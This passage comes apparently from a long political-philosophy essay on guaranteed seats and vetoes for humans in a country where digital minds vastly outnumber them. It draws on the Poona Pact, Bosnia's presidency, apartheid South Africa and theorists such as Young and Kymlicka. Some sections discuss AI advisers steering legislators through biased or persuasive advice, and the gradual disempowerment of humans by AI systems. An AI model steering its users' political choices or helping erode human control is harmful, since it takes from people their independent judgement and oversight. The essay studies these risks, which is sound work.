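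Mohandas Gandhi, who was in prison near Poona, said he could accept even over-representation for the Depressed Classes. He objected to separating them from other Hindus by law, which he thought would make untouchability permanent. On September 20 he began a fast to the death, and Ambedkar gave way within days. The scholar Gail Omvedt, quoted in Forward Press, called the fast "moral blackmail".

The Poona Pact roughly doubled the number of seats, to 148, but gave the final choice to all the voters in each constituency. Depressed Class voters would first hold a primary to pick four candidates for each seat. The primaries would end within ten years, while the reserved seats would last until both sides agreed to end them.

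Ambedkar later called the lost second vote "a priceless privilege". The Depressed Classes made up about a tenth of the voters in each constituency, enough to decide a close race between higher-caste candidates. With two votes, they would have had fewer members of their own, but all the other members would have had a reason to listen to them.

The two sides soon disagreed about the panel. Higher-caste representatives wanted four candidates to be the minimum for a valid primary. Ambedkar thought this was because a lone candidate would be the group's staunchest defender, while a panel of four would let higher-caste voters elect the least staunch. The committee in charge of the rules accepted Ambedkar's view that four was a maximum.

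By Ambedkar's count, Gandhi's party, the Indian National Congress, won 78 of the 151 reserved seats in the first elections under the pact, in 1937. Ambedkar complained that these members could not ask a question or move a resolution the party disliked. But he led a rival party, and many Depressed Class voters may have sincerely preferred Congress, so its victories do not prove that outsiders captured the seats. In Bombay, where Ambedkar's party was strongest, Congress won only 4 of 15.

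India kept joint electorates after independence and dropped the primaries. Pande found that members elected this way have still won some benefits for their groups, although the politicians Jensenius interviewed said they needed other groups' votes.

### A Croat member elected by Bosniaks

Bosnia's presidency, shared by a Bosniak, a Croat and a Serb, shows how outsiders can choose a group's representative. Voters in the Federation, the larger of the country's two regions, elect the Bosniak and Croat members, and each voter can choose which of the two contests to vote in. Bosniaks outnumber Croats there by about three to one, so they can elect both members.

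Željko Komšić won the Croat seat four times, largely with Bosniak votes. In 2006 he won with 39.6% of the vote while two Croat parties split much of the rest. In 2010 he won 60.6% without coming first in any Croat-majority municipality. A term limit kept him off the ballot in 2014, and the candidate of HDZ BiH, the main Croat nationalist party, won with 52.4%, mostly from Croat areas, as NDI reported. In 2018 Komšić led almost exclusively in places where Croats were not the largest group, according to CSIS's *General elections*. In 2022 he beat HDZ BiH's Borjana Krišto by 227,540 votes to 180,255, according to ElectionGuide.

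Komšić was eligible for the Croat seat because his father was a Croat and he declared himself one. He never promised to represent Croats as a bloc. He campaigned for a state based on individual citizenship, and some Croats agreed with him, but many others thought the seat existed to give their community a voice. *Licemjerno plašenje pričom o 2:1 protiv Bošnjaka i BiH u Predsjedništvu*, a partisan article in Večernji list BiH, describes the presidency of the past eight years as having two Bosniaks, one Serb and no Croats.

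The constitution barred Komšić from a third consecutive term in October 2026, and HDZ BiH's Darijana Filipović won the seat (Jerković 2026, *Bosna i Hercegovina nakon izbora*). She received 120,701 votes, about 60,000 fewer than Krišto had received in losing four years earlier. Turnout was lower, but the vote for Komšić's party fell more, with its candidate receiving about 150,000 fewer votes than Komšić had. Far fewer Bosniaks probably voted in the Croat contest. So even when Croats got the member most of them wanted, the result may have depended on what Bosniaks chose to do. Jutarnji list's *Tafra* (2026) quotes a Croatian politician who said the victory came despite the system and wanted a permanent guarantee.

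A Croat-only electorate would provide one, but Bosnia would then have to register voters by ethnicity. Jerković writes that international observers already criticise the country for restricting political rights by ethnicity and residence.

### Digital voters and the human seats

A joint electorate would work much worse for humans than for Croats or the Depressed Classes. If two human candidates competed for a seat in the thousand-to-one country and every human voted for the first, the second would still win with just over 50.05% of the digital vote. A united digital party could choose all 30 human members this way, repeating Komšić's situation in every seat. The results would be hard to challenge in court because every winner would be human.

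Ambedkar's double vote would not help either, because a thousandth of the voters in a constituency can almost never decide a close race, though a tenth often can.

A primary like the one in the Poona Pact would protect humans less than it seems. If each human casts one vote and the top k candidates reach the panel, a candidate is certain of a place with more than

1 / (k + 1)

of the human vote. For a panel of four, that is 20%. A candidate whom almost 80% of humans opposed could reach the panel and then win on digital votes. A faction with slightly more than 20% support in every constituency could take all the human seats.

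In 1947, S. Nagappa, a scheduled caste member of the assembly that drafted India's constitution, suggested a stronger check: the winner of a reserved seat would also need 35% of the scheduled caste vote. The assembly did not adopt it. A similar rule could require the winner of a human seat to get half of the human vote, but the seat might then stay empty whenever humans and digital minds disagreed.

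A separate electorate, in which only humans vote for the human members, is the better choice. The best argument for a joint electorate is that candidates who need votes from both groups have a reason to compromise. But where digital voters could elect the human members without human support, candidates would have to accommodate only digital voters. A separate electorate still carries a real risk, because candidates might compete by attacking digital minds, which could turn the majority against guaranteeing seats for humans.

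### Human members who depend on AI

Members elected only by humans could still lose their independence if they relied on AI to do the job. Politicians already use it. In 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, had ChatGPT write a bill about stolen water meters and told his colleagues only after they had passed it unanimously. In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said he often asked AI for a second opinion. The next month the US House of Representatives announced that up to 6,000 staff would get Microsoft's Copilot, which it had banned over security concerns the year before. That same month the British MP Tom Tugendhat mocked colleagues for reading out speeches that ChatGPT had written.

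These cases show that politicians use AI, which is different from deferring to it. The evidence is better on deference to lobbyists who supply ready-made bills. *Copy, Paste, Legislate*, a 2019 investigation by USA Today, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity, found that state legislators had copied more than 10,000 bills almost entirely from ready-made ones over eight years, and that more than 2,100 of these became law. *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (Hertel-Fernandez 2014) found that state legislators relied more on ready-made bills when they had less time, staff and experience. Human members would be short of time on every bill if their opponents thought a thousand times faster.

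Laura Davis argues in *Every bill will be an AI bill. Why isn't America fluent?* (Washington Examiner, 2026) that legislators who don't understand AI cannot tell when a lobbyist or vendor misdescribes it, so power moves to whoever can afford the best tools. Davis co-founded an AI company that works with legislators and so has a commercial interest in the argument, but the copied bills suggest the worry is reasonable.

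### Can AI advice change political decisions?

Experiments show that AI can shift people's political opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, had 76,977 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. The models were most persuasive when they filled their answers with factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

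*Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making*, by Fisher and colleagues (2025), includes a task closer to a legislator's work. American Democrats and Republicans played a mayor dividing money among four public services. Some of the 299 participants then discussed the budget with a model that had a liberal or conservative bias. They tended to shift their budgets toward the bias, even when it went against their own party.

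Neither experiment tested real legislators, who have parties, staff and firmer opinions. Kreps and Kriner (2023) did in *The Potential Impact of Emerging Technologies on Democratic Representation*, sending more than 32,000 emails to about 7,000 American state legislators. The legislators replied to emails written by GPT-3, a model from 2020, only about two percentage points less often than to emails written by people. That suggests they could not easily tell the difference, but it doesn't show whether such emails would change their votes.

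Even modest persuasion could matter in a small chamber. Suppose a harmful law needs the support of 16 of the 30 human members, and each member independently has a 60% chance of opposing it. The humans block it about 90% of the time. If AI advice lowers each member's chance of opposing it to 50%, they block it 57% of the time, and at 40%, 18% of the time. Members who all consult the same adviser might also make the same mistake.

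### Money and services

Digital minds could also influence human members by paying for their campaigns. Companies that build AI already spend heavily on politics. In August 2025, AI investors and executives launched Leading the Future, an American super PAC, with more than $100 million. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill. Digital minds that owned much of the economy could fund campaigns on a larger scale.

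Members would also need things that digital minds controlled, such as electricity, medical care, communications and a job after leaving office. A member whose elderly parent relied on a digital hospital might hesitate to vote against its owners, even if nobody made a threat. Rewards after office can also sway members, as they did some of Britain's hereditary peers.

### How humans could lose influence and keep their seats

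Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humans could lose control of society without any AI seizing power. Governments and economies serve people partly because people vote and partly because these institutions need them as workers, consumers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does this work better and more cheaply, competition pushes firms and states to replace people with it. The institutions then have less need to keep humans satisfied. Humans who lose influence in one area can then lose it in others, since companies that no longer need human workers can use their wealth to change laws and public opinion.

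Humans could keep their elections and reserved seats, and their members could keep debating and voting, while AI systems wrote the bills, ran the ministries and decided which options were affordable. No single change would look like a repeal of the guarantee, so a court would have nothing to strike down.

The argument is mostly theoretical. One possible comparison is with countries that live on oil revenue and so depend less on taxing their citizens. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) studied 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that oil wealth was associated with less democracy. But *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo 2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for oil to make them more authoritarian. Oil states still need soldiers and officials, so the comparison cannot show what would happen if a state needed almost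 no human work.

AI might also slow the process down. If every human had a capable AI adviser that was on their side, it could warn them when they were giving up too much power. Kulveit and colleagues reply that people who ignored efficient AI recommendations could still lose out to competitors. A human chamber that rejected every such recommendation might protect human control but make its voters poorer.

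### Would a ban on AI help work?

Banning AI help would probably leave the human members weaker. At two minutes a page, a person would need about 33 hours to read a 1,000-page bill that a digital member might finish in two minutes. Without AI, humans would miss harmful clauses or have to trust summaries from the members who wrote those clauses. Staff could also secretly break a ban, leaving the members who obeyed it less informed than those who did not. The California amendment described earlier avoids some of these problems by allowing AI for research, but AI can also steer a decision through its choice of which findings to present.

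### Disclosure and advisers of their own

A milder rule would require members to disclose which AI systems helped with a bill and who paid for them. Voters and journalists could use this information, but it might not protect the members themselves from AI influence. Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans policy messages written by AI. Most participants believed the labels, but the messages were just as persuasive when labeled as AI-written.

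The human chamber could run its own AI advisers, inspect them and keep their records from the other house. But if an adviser had a claim to political rights, the chamber could not fairly own it. The chamber would have to hire it as an employee or use simpler systems with no such claim, which might be less able to compete with digital legislators.

Members could compare the advice of several systems, but the systems might share faults. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) examined more than 350 models and found that on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Advisers from different developers would therefore be a weaker check than the same number of independent advisers. Members could improve the check by having one system argue for a bill and another against it, then asking human staff to verify the few claims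 on which the decision depends.

### Selection by lot

Choosing members by lot from the human roll would remove campaign donors' influence over who sits. If members served only one term, nobody could offer to help them win another.

But members chosen this way would have less experience and might depend more on advisers. *The Effects of Term Limits on State Legislatures* (Carey et al., 2006), a survey of legislators across the United States, found that term limits seemed to shift influence towards governors. Thirty people are also a small sample. If 40% of humans favoured abolishing the guarantee, a random chamber of 30 would have a majority for abolition about one time in ten, compared with less than one time in 1,000 for a chamber of 300. So a large body drawn by lot might work best as a check on elected members. For example, any bill that reduced human representation could require its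 approval.

### Secret ballots

Secret ballots in the chamber would make votes harder to buy. Dal Bó (2007), in *Bribing Voters*, shows how someone who can see each vote might buy a whole committee very cheaply. The briber promises each member a small payment for voting yes, and a very large one if that member's yes vote turns out to be decisive. Each member then gains by voting yes, whatever the others do. In a committee of 30 where a law needs 16 votes, all 30 vote yes, so no single vote is decisive and the briber makes only the small payments.

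A secret ballot breaks this scheme because the briber cannot tell who voted yes. The defence is incomplete, since a unanimous result reveals every vote, and a briber could still pay all the members if a bill passed. Secrecy also stops human voters from seeing whether their own member has betrayed them. Italy's parliament restricted secret votes in 1988 after rebels in the governing parties had repeatedly used them to defeat government bills. Secrecy had weakened party leaders' control over members, and it would weaken voters' control too. A reasonable compromise would be to hold public votes on most bills and secret ones where bribery or threats were most likely.

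### Limits on outside funding

The constitution could let only people on the human roll donate to candidates for the human seats, with a low limit per person. American law already bars foreign citizens from donating to election campaigns. Digital donors could get around these rules by paying humans to pass money on or by buying their own advertisements, so the limits would also have to cover independent spending. Public funding would help candidates refuse private money.

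The chamber would also need a secure budget for staff and advisers. The US Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment, which advised members on scientific questions, but a new majority closed it in 1995 by ending its funding. A digital majority that could not abolish the human chamber might instead stop paying for the experts who helped its members understand bills. The constitution could prevent this by giving the chamber a fixed share of public revenue, which its members could spend without the other house's approval.

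## Can a privilege for humans be justified?

Most theories of group representation would justify guaranteed seats for humans only after humans had become weak. Until then, several of them would justify seats for digital minds instead. The best argument for privileging humans is that they need things, such as food and clean air, that the digital majority may not. This argument supports a veto over a short list of laws much better than it supports a chamber that can stop any law.

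### Do the usual arguments for group representation cover humans?

Iris Marion Young's *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990) makes the best-known philosophical case for group representation. Young argues that when a democracy ignores group differences, privileged groups dominate it because they have more money and more practice at speaking. She concludes that oppressed groups should get public resources to organise, a formal say in decisions that decision-makers must show they have taken into account, and a veto over policies that affect them directly, such as land use on American Indian reservations.

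Young does not tie representation to population. Strict proportionality might give American Indians no seats, and might give women more seats than they need to be heard, since they would get half. American Indians are too few in most places to put pressure on politicians, so governments can often safely ignore them. Humans in the thousand-to-one country would be in a similar position. Young also thinks the US government should give up its absolute power to alter or eliminate Indian rights, which is an argument for entrenchment.

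But Young would give this representation only to oppressed or disadvantaged groups. When digital minds first got the vote, humans would own nearly everything and run every institution, while many digital minds might recently have been property, so the digital minds would have the better claim to seats and a veto. Humans might qualify later, but by then they would no longer have the votes to secure a guarantee.

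A constitution could avoid this problem by protecting whichever group was smaller, for example by guaranteeing it at least 30 of 100 seats. If a country began with 100 million humans and one million digital minds, and each digital mind made one copy a year, the guarantee would protect digital minds for seven years and humans after that. Both sides would have a reason to accept the rule. But it would also protect a small group that was rich and powerful, which Young's principle would not.

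In *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), the Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka gives two grounds for guaranteed seats. One is systemic disadvantage, which justifies seats only while the disadvantage lasts. The other is self-government. Kymlicka thinks indigenous peoples and national minorities have a stronger claim to it than immigrants, partly because most immigrants chose to move. Humans would resemble an indigenous people, since they were there first and had their own institutions. But digital minds would not have chosen to arrive, so humans could not argue that digital minds had accepted the terms.

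The argument from self-government also gives only limited support for human power in the national legislature. Kymlicka treats self-government mainly as a right to limit the central government's authority, not to share in it. But a self-governing group needs seats on any body that can change or interpret its powers, such as a constitutional court. Humans could use this argument to claim a territory with its own farms and housing, and some of the seats on the court that settles its disputes with the national government. The argument would not justify a human veto over laws for everyone else.

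Other philosophers ask when it matters that a group's representatives come from the group. Anne Phillips argues in *The Politics of Presence* (1995) that party programmes never cover everything, so members often have to use their own judgement, which depends partly on their experience. Mansbridge (1999), in *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?*, identifies four situations in which disadvantaged groups gain from having such members:

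- The groups distrust each other.
- The group's interests are "uncrystallized", meaning that people have not yet worked out what they are.
- The group has a history of political subordination.
- Its members see the government as having little legitimacy.

The first two could apply to humans early on, since nobody knows what humans would need in a country that ran at digital speed. The third would apply better to digital minds than to humans if people had owned them. *“A Contingent ‘Yes’” Revisited* (Mansbridge, 2023) argues that the effort worth spending on this kind of representation depends on how much it is needed, which counts against permanently fixing a large human share of seats.

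These arguments support giving humans a voice more than giving them the power to block legislation. Five human members could explain a danger to humans about as well as thirty. Digital members would be just as useful to humans, because only they would know what it was like to face deletion or run on failing hardware. Since digital minds may differ greatly from one another, a few digital members could not speak from experience for all of them.

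Thomas Christiano, in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), is more concerned with persistent minorities, groups that lose almost every vote. Christiano thinks that democracy has authority because it publicly treats everyone's interests as equally important, and that this authority weakens over people who never get their way. Abizadeh, in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy*, argues that majority rule can conflict with political equality because it does not account for the power that comes from belonging to a large group. Humans would not be a persistent minority just because they were few. If the digital parties were divided on most subjects, humans would lose regularly only on those that united them, so this argument supports design D better than C.

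### Should people with more at stake have more power?

Brighouse and Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality*, argue that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stakes, meaning how much it affects their interests. Equal votes are fair in a general election because citizens have roughly equal stakes. The same principle explains why towns decide local matters, and why nobody else may decide what you believe.

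They also prove a result about weighted voting. Let Iᵢ(x) measure how well person i does under option x, and let f be a function that gives extra weight to gains for the worst-off. If people vote according to their interests, and person i's vote between options x and y has weight

|f(Iᵢ(x)) − f(Iᵢ(y))|,

then the option with the higher total of f(Iᵢ) wins. This is because each side's votes add up to exactly what its members stand to gain or lose.

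In the thousand-to-one country, humans would win a weighted vote against a united digital electorate if the average human had more than 1,000 times as much at stake as the average digital citizen. Taking a $20,000 basic income from every human would give each digital citizen $20. Each side would have the same total amount of money at stake, but Brighouse and Fleurbaey measure stakes by human flourishing. If humans would starve without the income and digital citizens would gain only a small treat, humans should win.

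The same principle could also support the cut. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which adds up to 120 months of digital life. If digital citizens needed the $20 to survive, their combined stakes could be far greater than the humans'. So the principle protects humans reliably only while digital citizens can live comfortably without taking what humans need.

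Stakes also vary from one law to the next, so a fixed 30% of seats matches them poorly. A list of subjects on which humans have a veto matches them better, though still roughly. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, also favour weighting votes by how much people are affected, but think Brighouse and Fleurbaey's method faces serious objections.

The arguments differ in when they apply and in what they would justify:

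| Argument | Applies while humans are powerful? | Applies to digital minds too? | What it best supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oppression | No | Yes, if people own or mistreat them | Some seats, and D |
| Disadvantage | No | Yes, while it lasts | A, for a limited time |
| Self-government | Yes | Yes, if they form their own communities | Autonomy, not national seats |
| Presence | Partly | Yes | A, with a small share |
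| Persistent minority | No | Yes, while they keep losing | D |
| Stakes | Yes, on some subjects | Yes | D |

### Do human seats treat equals unequally?

Emma, the digital mind in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, begins as a composite of thousands of volunteers' brain scans and comes to think much as a person does. Emma could never hold a human seat. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed two principles in 2014 that make this objection more precise:

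- Substrate non-discrimination: two beings with the same functionality and conscious experience have the same moral status, even if they run on different material.
- Ontogeny non-discrimination: two such beings have the same moral status even if they came into existence in different ways.

Reserving seats for humans makes eligibility depend on substrate, origin or both. But the principles are about moral status, and Bostrom and Shulman give reasons why beings of equal status might deserve different treatment. Their interests may differ, as when a younger patient would benefit more from a life-saving treatment. Someone may have made a promise to one of them. People may also have special obligations to family and friends.

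The difference in interests is the strongest of these reasons for human seats, but it justifies special protection only on issues where human and digital needs differ. A promise could justify broader protection, though it is less clear why it would bind digital citizens created long after it was made.

Special obligations are a weaker reason. States spend more on their own citizens than on poorer foreigners, but digital citizens would not be foreigners. Shulman and Bostrom point out that people might have closer ties to an AI they work with than to a human on the other side of the world. A digital majority could also use the same argument to favour its own kind. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether discriminating in favour of humans would be like racial supremacy. In *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, Schwitzgebel calls the objection that AIs belong to another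 species "noxious bigotry".

Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-patient" for a being with greater moral status than a human. Some philosophers deny that such a being is possible. But if some digital minds were super-patients, even equal treatment could give them less than they deserve, and human privileges would be harder to defend.

### Would people accept the same rule among humans?

Shulman and Bostrom suggest testing a rule for digital minds by asking whether it would be acceptable for non-digital minds in similar circumstances. Suppose some humans could make adult duplicates of themselves that did not need to eat, and these duplicates came to outnumber everyone else by a thousand to one. The reserved chamber or guaranteed seats would then go to the people who could not copy themselves.

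Design A would probably be acceptable. The duplicates would still hold 70 of the 100 seats, and many people would think it wrong for the others to lose all representation because their neighbours could afford copies. B would be easier to accept for ordinary laws because it would only delay what the duplicates wanted, but it would need an exception for emergencies. C would fail the test because 0.1% of citizens could stop the duplicates from funding a treatment that only duplicates needed. D would pass if the list was short and covered both groups' needs. People who eat could block a law that endangered the food supply, and the duplicates could block one that made it easier to delete them.

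The test also changes who should get the guarantee. Among humans, it would be fair to base the guarantee on whether people copied themselves, and someone who had given up the ability to copy themselves would deserve the same protection as someone who never had it. Schwitzgebel notes that an AI might be impossible to duplicate if it relied on fragile or uncontrollable processes. Other people's copies could outvote that AI as easily as they could outvote a human, but it could not hold a seat reserved for humans.

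A constitution could open the reserved seats to any mind that could not copy itself or had given up doing so. But a company could then manufacture a billion different minds and fill the seats with members who did not have human needs such as food. It would be safer to address copying by making copies share a vote, and to base a human veto on the needs that only humans have.

### South Africa's parliament of 1983

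The hardest comparison is with apartheid South Africa. Its 1983 constitution created a chamber of 178 members for white people, one of 85 for "coloured" people (the official category for people of mixed descent) and one of 45 for Indians. Black South Africans, who were nearly three-quarters of the population, had no seats and could not vote for any of the chambers.

Each chamber made laws on its own group's affairs, such as schools and housing. Bills on general matters, such as defence, went to all three. If the chambers disagreed, the president could send the bill to a council of 60 members, 45 of whom the white chamber and the president chose. In 1986 the council passed two security laws that the coloured and Indian chambers had refused to approve. White members also had 50 of the 88 votes in the college that elected the president.

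The ratio roughly matched the sizes of the three groups, so comparing their seats per head would reveal little of the injustice. The constitution excluded most of the population and kept white politicians in control of the rest. Most registered coloured and Indian voters stayed away from the first elections in August 1984, and the UN Security Council declared the constitution null and void that month.

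A human chamber would have some of the same features. The law would assign people to groups they could not leave, and the group in power would write the rules before sharing any power. White politicians also said they were protecting a minority that would be overwhelmed if everyone could vote.

But digital citizens would have the vote, and under A they would hold most of the seats, so humans could not govern alone. White South Africans controlled the army and most of the land, and they had the same biological needs as black South Africans. Humans in the thousand-to-one country might be poor and weak, and they would need food, which the digital majority would not.

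These differences would be smaller at the start. When digital minds first got the vote, humans would control the army and most of the wealth, and a guarantee of 60 seats out of 100 would let them keep governing. Denying digital minds the vote, or giving them only an advisory chamber, would be even closer to apartheid if they had a claim to equal rights. C is also uncomfortably close, because humans could use an absolute veto to preserve any law they had made while ruling alone, including one that treated digital minds as property.

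South Africa dropped its racial chambers after apartheid. Its 1993 interim constitution entitled any party with at least 20 of the 400 seats in the National Assembly to a share of cabinet posts for five years, whatever the race of its voters. A neutral rule like this would avoid the objection to reserving seats by kind, but a human party with 0.1% of the vote would not qualify.

### Does the argument from compromise support political power?

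Shulman and Bostrom's compromise, in which humans get 0.01% of all resources, can be justified even if humans don't deserve a privilege. For a total utilitarian, who wants the greatest sum of well-being, it is about 99.99% as good as giving everything to the digital minds that benefit most. By ordinary human standards, it might be more than 90% as good as giving humans everything, because the economy would be so large. Shulman and Bostrom recommend this kind of compromise partly in case one side's moral theory is wrong. They compare it to protecting other minorities that are expensive to support, including disabled people, white rhinos and the British royal family.

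The compromise is cheap because resources can be divided. A veto is different, because blocking a law blocks it for everyone. If the digital economy doubled every year, a human veto that stopped all growth would cost 0.01% of output after

log₂(1.0001) years,

or about 76 minutes. Few laws could affect growth that much, but the example shows how a small group with a veto could impose costs far larger than its share of resources. A fixed share of seats under A would cost a united digital majority almost nothing, but only because humans could not outvote it.

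So the argument supports political power for humans mainly as a way to stop the legislature from taking their 0.01%. A veto over confiscation and cuts to the basic income would help protect that share, but a veto over how digital citizens ran their data centres would not, unless the data centres threatened human survival.

Some contractarian theories, which base justice on what parties would agree to, might give humans a larger share while they were powerful. Shulman and Bostrom warn that this approach can come close to "might makes right". It would also offer humans little once they lost their bargaining power, when they would most need a guarantee.

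### What if digital minds had no moral status?

If digital minds turned out to have no moral status, nobody would owe them a vote, and reserving seats for humans would not discriminate against anyone. But 30 seats out of 100 would then be far too few, because the other 70 members would have no interests of their own to represent. Brighouse and Fleurbaey hold that individuals with no stake in a decision should have no formal power over it. Digital minds should then lose the vote, but humans with only 30 seats or a veto could not take it away without digital support.

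Guaranteed seats are therefore a poor remedy for mistakenly giving machines the vote. A veto under D could limit the harm by protecting food and the basic income. Refusing digital minds any rights until everyone was certain would also be risky. Schwitzgebel compares deleting an AI that has a 15% chance of being a person, to save the price of a Disney subscription, to rolling a die that kills somebody if it lands on 1.

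Digital minds might also have moral status without a claim to vote. Bauböck (2026) argues in *Can Human and Non-human Animals be Political Equals?* that animals may be humans' moral equals but can hardly be equal citizens of a state, because they cannot acquire the abilities that political office and deliberation require. A digital mind that could suffer but not follow a debate would be in a similar position. Someone else could speak for it, and it would not need its own vote.

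A digital majority could turn this argument against humans by claiming that nobody who thinks at human speed can take part in its politics. It might offer humans kind and well-informed digital guardians instead of seats. *Political Animals* (Donaldson, Kymlicka and colleagues, 2026) objects to a similar arrangement for animals, which it calls "political wardship". Brighouse and Fleurbaey give humans a better answer. They would treat everyone above a basic threshold of moral competence equally, and they reject extra votes for experts because knowing more does not give anyone a right to represent other people's interests.
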